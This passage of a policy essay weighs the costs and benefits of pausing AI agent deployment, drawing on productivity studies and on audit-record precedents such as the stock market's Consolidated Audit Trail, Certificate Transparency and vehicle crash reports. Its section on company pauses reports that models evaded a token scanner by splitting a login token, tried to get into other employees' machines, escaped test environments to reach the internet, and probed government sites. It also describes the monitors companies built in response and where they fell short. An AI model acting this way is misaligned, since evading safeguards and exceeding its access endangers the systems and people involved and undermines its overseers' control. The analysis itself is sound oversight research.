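With *X* and *H* both starting at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. A firm can loosen that limit by moving people to the later stages, as Demirer advises in an article by Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

### Profits across whole companies

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between use and results at companies in *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. But only 37% of all respondents said AI had added anything to operating profit, about the same as the year before.

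The 37% figure covers every kind of AI, including chatbots, so it can't isolate the profit from agents. It also counts companies rather than money, so a company that already reported some profit from AI could double that profit without changing the figure. However, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, though this too is self-reported. One in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

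National statistics also don't separate the effects of agents from those of everything else. In March 2026, the blogger aleximas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised figures were starting to show gains from AI. Those gains would come from AI in general, much of which would stay in use during a pause on agents.

### Customers, applicants and patients

Outside software, the best evidence comes from randomised trials of agents that deal with the public. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 trial at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. For 302 of the workers, an agent answered standard queries while they supervised and took over when necessary. Chats about those queries became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point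 scale. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

The workers also had more attention for the queries that the agent couldn't handle, and ratings for those rose by 0.09 points. Standard queries made up only 5.8% of all chats, so the average chat became just 3.2%, or about 15 seconds, shorter. Agents have improved a great deal since 2024, so a newer one could probably handle a larger share of chats.

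This trial also gives some idea of how much worse chats go when a failure is noticed late. When the monitoring software called in a worker only after detecting that the customer was frustrated, chats took 40.8% longer than similar chats handled entirely by people, and ratings were 0.93 points lower. When supervisors stepped in earlier on their own initiative, chats took 9.5% longer and ratings were 0.52 points lower. Some of the difference may come from harder cases, because Wang and colleagues could not tell which customers in the human-only group would have become frustrated with an AI agent.

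Hiring is a more encouraging example. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive a job offer, and more of them started work and stayed in the job. The firm randomised 67,056 applications and left the hiring decisions to human recruiters, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). But the recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from the AI interviews, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of the interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. If the number of vacancies was fixed, some of the offers may have gone to AI-interviewed applicants instead of others, so better retention is a clearer benefit.

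Working with AI agents can improve the quality of some parts of a job and lower the quality of others. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements either with AI agents or in all-human teams. People working with agents produced 50% more advertisements each and wrote better text, but all-human teams produced better images.

People kept the final say at Taobao and in the hiring trial. A rule that allowed agents to work only under such supervision would keep most of these benefits, while a complete halt would lose them.

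In healthcare, delay could do harm, but the evidence is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* estimates, from a sample of 837 calls, that AI could manage 50% to 65% of incoming calls. This projection doesn't show that any patient saw a doctor sooner.

*AI-augmented communication improves HIV PrEP initiation and persistence* describes an AI system that communicates with people about PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. Staff reported saving time, and no harm from the chatbot was documented, though how reassuring that is depends on how carefully anyone looked for harm. If such outreach gets people to start the medicine earlier, delaying it could lead to infections that later deployment would not reverse. But this system is closer to a chatbot than an agent, so a pause on agents might not affect it. The same argument about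 delay applies to an agent that finds security holes before attackers do, but none of these studies measures how many attacks such an agent prevents.

### What a lost month costs

Suppose an agent saves a bank $40,000 a month. A three-month pause costs the bank $120,000, and then the savings resume at the same rate. A pause of a few months loses only the benefits of those months, though people who oppose a pause sometimes count everything agents might ever achieve as lost. The exceptions are that some losses are permanent, such as an infection an agent would have prevented, and that early use may teach people things that make later use more valuable.

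Researchers disagree about how much people learn by using AI tools. In a study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, by about half after three months and by 99% after nine. The researchers think much of the gain comes from accumulated use, but they call this an association because productive developers also accumulate more use. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The gain from using it fell, then levelled off, and rose sharply only when a better model, Opus 4.5, came out. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models explain most of the growth.

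He and colleagues could not settle this with their own data. They tried to isolate the effect of new models by looking for a jump after each release, but found an equally large jump after a fake release date chosen as a check.

How much a team would lose by pausing depends heavily on whether AI's benefits grow because the models improve or because the team gains experience. As a rough illustration, AI might raise a team's output by an average of 40% in the first six months and by 100% after that, until the team replaces the tool in three years, whether or not it pauses. If the improvement comes from better models, a team that pauses for six months loses only the weaker early gains, equal to 2.4 months of its ordinary output, because it then starts with the better model. If the improvement comes from experience, the team still has to go through the weaker months after the pause, so it loses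 six months of the 100% gain, equal to six months of ordinary output.

A small case study, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), suggests that learning to use agents matters. Engineers at a small or medium-sized company used an agent to program industrial robots. It made them more productive only on very repetitive code, but results improved as they learned to use it and as it was adapted to their work. Experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots.

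A pause that exempted supervised trials would preserve some of this learning. Data from 11,069 chats over 17 days showed Alibaba that its agent lowered customers' ratings. But a trial with a few loan officers would not give the others any practice. These studies also don't follow people who stopped using agents and started again, so they can't show how much skill people keep after a break.

### How long a failure can last

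The benefits of an agent also depend on how quickly somebody catches its faults. Let *B* be the monthly benefit of one use of an agent, after paying for computing and human review, and let *F* be the number of new faults per month. As before, each fault does immediate harm *H*₀ and further harm *h* for every hour until somebody notices it, and *L* is the detection lag in hours. The net monthly benefit is

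*B* − *F* × (*H*₀ + *h* × *L*),

which reaches zero when

*L* = (*B*/*F* − *H*₀) / *h*.

In a hypothetical case, the bank's onboarding agent brings in $40,000 a month and develops two new faults a month, perhaps because a supplier changes the model. Each fault does $2,000 of immediate harm and another $50 for every hour it lasts. The harm cancels the benefit if each fault lasts 360 hours, or 15 days.

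| Detection lag | Monthly harm | Net monthly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $6,400 | $33,600 |
| 9 days | $25,600 | $14,400 |
| 15 days | $40,000 | $0 |
| 8 weeks | $138,400 | −$98,400 |

In incidents during training or testing, OpenAI's lag of nine days would be shorter than the break-even lag of 15 days, and its lag of up to eight weeks would be longer. If the bank doubled the number of applications the agent handled, and the benefit and the harm from each fault both doubled, the break-even lag would stay at 15 days, but the bank would gain or lose twice as much.

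If the bank bears a third of the harm and counts only that third, it will see the agent as worthwhile until the lag reaches about 48 days.

Most of the real figures for this calculation are missing. The productivity studies count pull requests, chats and job offers, so even the monetary value of *B* is uncertain. They don't measure *F*, *H*₀, *h* or *L* for agents in everyday use. Companies that disclosed incidents have reported a few lags, but not the harm per hour. The harm to someone like the wrongly rejected loan applicant is especially hard to price, because it depends on what other loan she can get.

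Even so, a pause could pay for itself in this illustration. With a nine-day lag, a three-month pause would forgo $43,200 of net benefit. If the bank used those months to cut the lag to one day, it would then gain $19,200 a month more than with the nine-day lag and recover the loss in two and a quarter months. But the bank might have made the same improvement while the agent was running. The pause yields a larger net benefit only if that would have taken more than about five and a quarter months.

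## Whether a pause can be made to hold

That calculation assumes that someone can stop the agents, keep them stopped while monitoring improves, and judge when the monitoring is good enough. Several events in 2026 test those assumptions. OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly halted parts of their own work, the US government cut customers off from two models, and JPMorgan Chase barred other companies' agents from acting in its customers' accounts. The table covers the halts at the two AI companies.

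| Pause | What stopped | Condition for resuming | Length | Who judged the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | Employees' use of a model built for long tasks | New tests, and monitoring of whole sequences of actions | Not published | OpenAI |
| US government order, 12 June | All customers' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An end to the government's security concerns | 18 days until the controls ended | US government |
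| Anthropic, from 23 July | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Live monitoring, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers | At most 39 days for outside tests, less for internal ones | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Higher-risk training environments | Live monitoring and, for some, manual review | Several weeks, with some still halted on 31 August | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | Reward-based training of its latest models meant for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold | OpenAI |
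| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days, counted from the escape that led to it | OpenAI |

### What the companies stopped

Only one of the companies' voluntary halts was a deployment pause. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had given some employees a model that could work alone for long periods, but the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions. In one case, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token into two pieces that the scanner did not recognise. OpenAI withdrew access and turned such failures into new tests. Before restoring limited access, it also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session.

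Both sides of the argument about learning from use can cite this episode. OpenAI discovered the failures, which its existing tests had missed, because people were using the model. But it took the model out of use while it built the monitor.

OpenAI checked the result itself by replaying a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though the company gives no figures. OpenAI judged every missed action to be of low severity, but an outside reviewer might have called two of them serious. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines. In the other, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop if the command had not timed out.

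On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing old test records, found signs that its models had reached the internet, and immediately stopped all its cybersecurity tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Reuters reported on 31 August that the outside tests had resumed. In between, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to commit to new practices, such as confirming before every test that the environment is sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) presents an independent review by METR as a future step, so the tests restarted before any outsider had reported on the changes.

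The same post describes a freeze in April, when Anthropic allowed no changes to its reward-based training environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, and had to fix and recertify each one before using it again. This condition was unusually concrete, since somebody could check each environment against a written specification. But Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

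OpenAI's August pause was more disruptive. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays" to research. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. That is probably a better guide to the overhead of monitoring agents that use tools than the 1% Anthropic reached when checking only a model's output.

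A month later a model in training escaped anyway, and OpenAI stopped again. The Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, carried by KQED, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and says it expected to pause again. The report places the decision on or just after 25 September, five days after the escape, so the full halt may have lasted about six days instead of 11. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the halt OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted training on 1 October. They also found one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the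 exercise helped people outside the company too.

These pauses show that a company can stop its own agents and use the time to build controls. This was easier because the agents ran on systems the company controlled and its own staff could do the necessary work. The longest halt to tests lasted less than six weeks. No company could finish an industry-wide system of agent identifiers by pausing its own agents in this way.

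The companies' controls also tended to cover only the activity that had worried them. OpenAI had already restored access to its long-running model, with the new monitor, when other agents attacked Hugging Face during tests that the company's misalignment monitors did not cover. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, with strict criteria for when each team could return. It concedes that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, during which its models later broke into real systems. A bank that paused its onboarding agent and repaired that agent's logs could similarly overlook an agent in its legal department.

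A company can also resume too soon, as OpenAI did in early July. Agents were back on the internet a day after it restarted its cybersecurity tests.

### The interruption that reached customers

None of the companies' voluntary halts appears to have cut off customers, and a business running agents on a released model could have continued all summer without noticing a pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued in August. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

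Customers did lose access in June, but the government was responsible. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) says that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026) says that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not verify customers' nationality in real time. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back early under a separate approval. Fortune (2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls at the end of the month, after working with the company to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests.

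The order is the best evidence that a government can interrupt deployment quickly. It covered two named models from one company, which could disable them centrally. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The suspension is much weaker evidence for a pause on agents. The models also powered ordinary chatbots, and the reason for the order had nothing to do with agents' records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could have moved their agents to one of those or to a competitor's model, though nobody seems to have measured how many did.

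The order also had drawbacks of the kind that opponents of a pause predict. Dozens of security leaders warned that it could weaken US cyber defences because people who protect computer systems use such models to find flaws, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Anthropic argued that no company can currently make a model resist every jailbreak, so a rule requiring this would halt practically all new releases. A pause "until agents can be audited" would have the same problem if the regulator required a perfect record, but it could end if the regulator instead listed the fields that a trace must contain.

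Because users' nationality could not be checked, an order about some users led to a shutdown for all of them. Banks have similar trouble telling agents from people.

### JPMorgan's ban

On 13 October Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" into customer accounts. In *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026), a spokesperson says that the bank refuses such agents "when we detect" them using a customer's login details. But a bank cannot refuse an agent that it mistakes for the customer.

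Many banks cannot determine whether an agent is following a customer's instructions, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and one executive said their bank struggled to tell one agent from another. Some agents have phoned call centres, so a block on the website would not stop them. Mills relied on unnamed sources. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Reuters separately reported that banks were blocking agents, but only Axios reported that agents had gone beyond their instructions.

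Without identifiers, a bank has to guess which logins come from agents based on behaviour, such as how fast someone clicks. Suppose a bank handles a million logins a day and 1% of them come from agents. If its detector recognises 90% of the agents and mistakes 1% of human customers for agents, it will stop 9,000 agents, miss 1,000, and lock out 9,900 people. The bank would have to cut its error rate for human customers to 0.1% before people made up only about a tenth of those it blocked. These numbers are hypothetical, but any bank where agents are still a small share of logins will have the same problem. Charles Schwab's count of 10 to 20 blocked attempts a week also can't include agents that nobody recognised.

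Identifiers would give customers less reason to hand over their passwords, though they would not make a disguised agent easier to detect. A ban can work against that benefit, because it blocks agents that identify themselves but may miss those that imitate people.

JPMorgan reduces that problem by letting outside agents read some data, such as balances, through approved services like Plaid, though they cannot send money or pay bills. The bank has set no date for allowing more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a protocol called Poppy, through which a personal agent could identify itself and get the customer's permission. Meta has a commercial reason to make the protocol work because it wants banks to admit its own agent, Muse. JPMorgan would still have to trust the protocol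 and change its systems to accept it.

The bank's new terms, which hold customers responsible for what their agents do, suggest that it expects some agents to get past the ban. The terms protect the bank when it fails to detect an agent, but they don't help it detect one.

JPMorgan still runs agents internally, plans to offer them to customers, and has begun a pilot of Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest. Outside agents could draw deposits away from the bank, so it is hard to know how much of the ban is about security. Still, the bank can keep a full trace of its own tool and switch it off, which it can't do with Muse.

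Other organisations have adopted similar bans without a government order. National Law Review mentions Delta and Yelp as examples. The Canadian Press' *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reports that RBC, BMO and TD were blocking outside agents by 28 October, while Scotiabank was limiting them and National Bank was only monitoring developments. Such bans can spread quickly because each organisation controls its own systems.

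They have also left gaps between companies. Wells Fargo accepts outside agents at the customer's risk. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers trade through AI assistants, but they must approve each trade and the assistants can't withdraw money. In The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), the investor David Sacks points to American Express, whose customers can connect to Muse through an authorised link that they can limit or revoke. Sacks considers read-only access a sensible interim step and wants banks to support agents that follow a customer's instructions. A customer who wants an agent to do more than read can already move some business to a company that allows it.

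### When competitors keep going

The same pressure discourages AI companies from pausing alone. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in an essay of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* sets out the three steps he proposed. AI companies would give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, as the other two depend on other companies and governments.

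Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a month from an agent. If one withdraws its agent for three months while the other keeps selling, it loses $30 million. If a fifth of its customers also switch for good, it loses another $2 million a month after the pause. If both withdraw their agents for three months, each loses $30 million but neither loses customers to the other.

An agreement would therefore prevent the lasting loss, though not the immediate one. Each company would still gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Amodei's evaluators could help, since they could see whether a company had kept its word. But his plan is about how fast companies improve their models. Evaluators inside a few AI laboratories could not tell whether a bank had stopped using an agent to rate loan applicants.

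President Donald Trump did not support the plan either. He called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and, citing competition with China, said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought that industries could regulate themselves and that hasty rules would make the US lose the race. The Week also quotes National Review's suspicion that leading companies ask for regulation because it would protect their position. This suspicion is a fair reason to examine the terms of any agreement, but it does not show that the risks are invented.

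The argument about China is stronger against a pause on training than against one on particular uses. If every US lender had to stop using agents to rate applicants, none would lose customers to another US lender by complying, and few applicants could borrow from a lender in China instead. A pause on use could still weaken US AI companies by reducing the revenue that pays for new models. Trump's position is also less uniform than his words suggest, since his administration had cut off two of Anthropic's models three months earlier.

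Vice President JD Vance argued that AI companies already have the power to prevent bad outcomes. "If you're building Frankenstein," he said, "stop." The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support his argument, because both companies did stop some of their work. But the companies themselves chose what to stop and when to restart. None of these pauses tested whether a company would withdraw a profitable agent from customers while competitors kept selling theirs.

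In Congress, Sanders and Casar's bill does mention deployment, but only in a ban on artificial superintelligence, as Common Dreams describes it.

### Who would have to stop

A pause across the economy would have to reach thousands of organisations that neither build models nor publish what they do with them. A government could act through the companies that host the most capable models, as in the June order, and tell them to refuse any request that lets a model use tools. That would halt many agents but also break simpler products that use a tool to look up the weather or search a document. A narrower order, such as one against agents that rate borrowers, would require the host to know what each customer was using the model for, and the customer might not tell it.

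Some agents would remain out of reach. Suppose the large hosts handle 80% of agent work, and a quarter of that work moves elsewhere when they stop. That moved work is 20% of the original total, and the 20% the hosts never handled would also continue, so 40% would remain beyond the authorities' easiest point of control. Criminals would have no reason to comply. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly helped to breach at least 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 credit card records.

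An authority could enforce a pause more easily in an industry that it already supervises. Bank examiners can demand internal records and interview staff, so they could check whether a bank had stopped using its onboarding agent to rate applicants, even if the agent carried no identifier. They could also test whether the agent's logs were good enough for the bank to resume using it. They would have more trouble with a small online lender that ran a downloaded model on its own machines and told applicants that a person had read their files.

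## Whether the infrastructure gets built without a pause

If nobody can stop that lender from using its agent, the lender will improve its records only if something else gives it a reason to. Srikumar and Nguyen see network security as an encouraging precedent, but companies in that field were mostly protecting themselves. The loan applicant has a harder problem, because she needs records that the lender keeps. Three precedents are closer to her case: records of orders on US stock markets, of the certificates that identify websites, and of automated vehicle crashes. In each, people improved the records while the activity continued, but at very different speeds.

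### Following a stock order

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full account. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the markets, had only partial records. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes a system for requesting trade data from brokers, which had begun as a paper questionnaire. It also describes separate audit trails for shares and options, which had grown out of legal settlements in 1996 and 2000. Combining these sources was slow and led to errors, and some had no precise field in common for matching records. A bank and a credit bureau would have the same trouble matching their logs without a shared agent identifier.

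Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single record of orders for shares and options across all US markets. Trading continued throughout the years that followed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the CAT |
| July 2012 | The SEC adopts a rule requiring the exchanges to design and run it |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves the exchanges' plan |
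| September 2021 | FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, retires the older audit trail for shares |
| July 2024 | The exchanges and FINRA report that the CAT is complete |
| January 2026 | The SEC permanently ends the collection of customers' personal details |
| November 2026 | The SEC proposes to take over the CAT itself |

The finished system does roughly what a trace across several companies would have to do. Each firm that handles an order gives every event an identifier, and a central database uses the identifiers to link the events into one history, from the original order to its execution or cancellation.

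It took 14 years partly because the exchanges and FINRA had to agree on everything and pay for a system that mainly serves regulators. They missed their first reporting deadline, in November 2017, by a year, and replaced the contractor in 2019. The SEC could fine the exchanges, but it was never likely to close the New York Stock Exchange because a database was late. It eventually sought a milder penalty. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* set milestone dates and would have reduced the share of costs the exchanges could recover through fees if they missed those dates.

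In 2016 the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The 2025 budget was more than $248 million, mainly because the system handled far more data than planned. The plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The cost per million records actually fell, from about $3.80 in the original estimate to about $1.60 when the 2025 budget is spread over the 2024 volume. A bank that budgets for traces based on its agents' current activity could also underestimate the volume.

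The SEC and the exchanges then cut the system back. In 2020 the SEC excused the exchanges from collecting customers' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers, and in 2025 it did the same for the names and addresses of individual Americans. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades under a code, but they have to ask the broker who the customer is. That protects investors' privacy and makes the database less attractive to thieves, but slows investigations. In March 2026 the SEC also imposed a spending cap and let the exchanges delete data older than three years, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The 2026 budget was about $156 million, still almost three times the original estimate.

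Nobody has settled who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). A federal appeals court struck down one funding model in 2025, and InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) links that ruling to the year's cost cuts. The SEC approved another model in March 2026, and an industry group challenged it within days. In November, the SEC (2026) proposed to run the CAT itself with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same data. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC had concluded that a system with 29 owners was too difficult to administer. The public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

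Supporters of parallel development can point out that the CAT exists and works. FINRA (2026) calls the CAT's role essential, and the SEC wants to keep it. But the number of agents would grow more than 16,000-fold in 14 years if it doubled every year.

Regulators also responded to the flash crash with a limit on trading, which arrived much sooner. In June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a five-minute trading halt for any of several hundred large stocks whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The halts needed no new record of who had placed which order. This supports limiting what agents can do while the records are unfinished.

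Agents would be harder to cover than stock orders in some respects. An order has a price, a size and a time, and only licensed firms can bring one to an exchange. Agents do many kinds of work, and no regulator has a list of the organisations that run them. But a bank that wants to trace its own agent has a much smaller project, which it can finish without the consent of 28 other owners.

### Certificates that browsers refuse

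A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. In the summer of 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued themselves certificates for Google and many other sites. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and did not tell the public about the intrusion. The Google certificate was seven weeks old when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum why Chrome was warning him about it. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted 531 false certificates and found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had connected to Google through the false one, which would have let someone read the traffic. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and by the end of September it was bankrupt.

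Engineers at Google designed a remedy called Certificate Transparency and published the specification in 2013. It works in four steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set period, usually a day.
3. The browser looks for these timestamps when it connects to the site, and refuses the certificate if they are missing.
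4. Site owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

The entries are linked by digital fingerprints, much like the signed records in the Aegis test, so an operator can't quietly remove one.

Google introduced the third step in stages. From January 2015 it applied only to the most expensive class of certificates, and the only penalty for not logging one was that Chrome didn't display the company's name in green. That September, the logs showed that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for Google's own address without permission. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate from June 2016. It planned to extend the rule to all authorities in October 2017, but postponed the deadline by six months and kept to the new date. Apple adopted a similar requirement later in 2018.

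The change took less than seven years from the breach, and it needed neither a law nor a pause. Many authorities and log operators, including Google, paid for it, so there is no single budget to compare with the CAT's. The authorities complied because a certificate that Chrome refuses is almost worthless, and a customer who has bought one can easily go to another authority.

A credit bureau or a website could try to act as the same kind of gatekeeper for agents. But a website may mistake an unidentified agent for a customer, whereas a browser can always detect a missing timestamp. The gatekeeper also needs a large share of the market. Chrome had one, so a site owner could hardly tell visitors to use another browser.

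Certificates are also public, so anyone can search a log of them, whereas a trace of a loan application contains somebody's credit file. Public logs would therefore work better for a register of agent identifiers than for traces. A bank could publish only the fingerprint of each trace, so that an auditor who later saw the full record could tell whether the bank had changed it. The log would still not prove that the trace was complete. Certificate Transparency has a similar limit, because it shows that an authority issued a certificate but not what the site did with it.

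### Crash reports and a suspended permit

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. The vehicles stayed on the road, but companies had to file a first report within one day of learning of a serious crash, and the agency could fine them about $23,000 for each day of a violation.

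By mid-May 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance and 130 of vehicles with automated driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. NHTSA warned against using these numbers to rank companies, since they were not adjusted for how far each company's cars had driven. Some manufacturers also receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others may hear of a crash only when a customer complains.

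If two firms each have 100 crashes, and one detects 90 while the other detects 20, the first looks more than four times as dangerous. A duty to report agents' failures would create the same problem unless it came with a minimum standard for records. Otherwise a bank could have fewer failures to report by monitoring its agents less.

A 2023 crash in San Francisco shows what can happen when a company has the record but doesn't share all of it. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of the whole sequence. According to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, its staff played the video for officials the next day, but connection problems interrupted it and the staff did not mention the dragging.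 Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed that the company had misrepresented the crash. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service across the country. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, a criminal fine of $500,000 for a false report, and $112,500 to a state regulator. Those sums were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into the business. Losing the permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. The suspension applied only to Cruise, and the rest of the industry, including its competitor Waymo, could keep operating.

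California had also made recording a condition of using the cars, so this is partly an example of conditional deployment. Its law required automated vehicles to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. Legislators had left out the period after the collision, when the dragging happened, much as the bank in the earlier example had left out the birth date. Investigators could see what happened only because Cruise had recorded more than the law required.

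NHTSA loosened its order in 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. But the order had produced a national set of crash records within its first year, far faster than the CAT. This was quick because companies had to report rare events and did not have to connect their systems.

An agent's mistake can leave less evidence than a car crash. A serious crash usually leaves an injured person, a damaged vehicle and often a police report, which investigators can compare with the company's account. A loan applicant rejected by an agent has only a letter to go on. Agents also have no number plates to identify them, and in most industries an organisation can start using one without a permit, so there is no permit to suspend.

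### Europe's logs, postponed

The European Union has gone furthest towards a legal duty to keep such records. Its AI Act classes the assessment of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so the rules would cover a European bank's onboarding agent if it rated loan applicants. Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
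- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 imposes the same minimum on the deployer, here the bank, which must also monitor the system. If the bank has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

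Banks must keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires. For large companies, fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Six months would be long enough for an applicant who complained after six weeks. It might be too short to show that the agent had rated one district harshly, since that pattern would be visible only across many cases. Article 12 also leaves the log's contents fairly open. It lists minimum fields for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, but not for credit assessment. A bank might comply with a log that omitted the birth date, unless a technical standard or a regulator required it.

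These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply were late.

Deployment continued while late standards put off the duty. A pause until the standards were ready would have kept the agent out of use and given the bank a reason to help finish them. In the additional 16 months, a bank whose agents produce five hidden failures a day would accumulate more than 2,400. The Act would not yet require the bank to keep the logs that might reveal them, though banking and data protection law still apply.

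The delay may also have effects after it ends. As originally passed, the Act exempted most high-risk systems already in use when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If the same exemption applies to the new date, a bank that launches its agent in November 2027 could avoid the logging duty until it significantly changes the agent's design. Agents change so often that the exemption might not last, but it gives firms a reason to deploy before the rules take effect.

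Europe thus has the deadline and penalty that supporters of a pause say parallel development usually lacks. But its legislators moved the deadline when industry was not ready. Google also delayed its deadline for certificates by six months, but it could decide alone and had little to gain from a second delay.

### A register for consumers' agents

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would create a gatekeeper's list in the United States. He introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, with no cosponsors, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending there.

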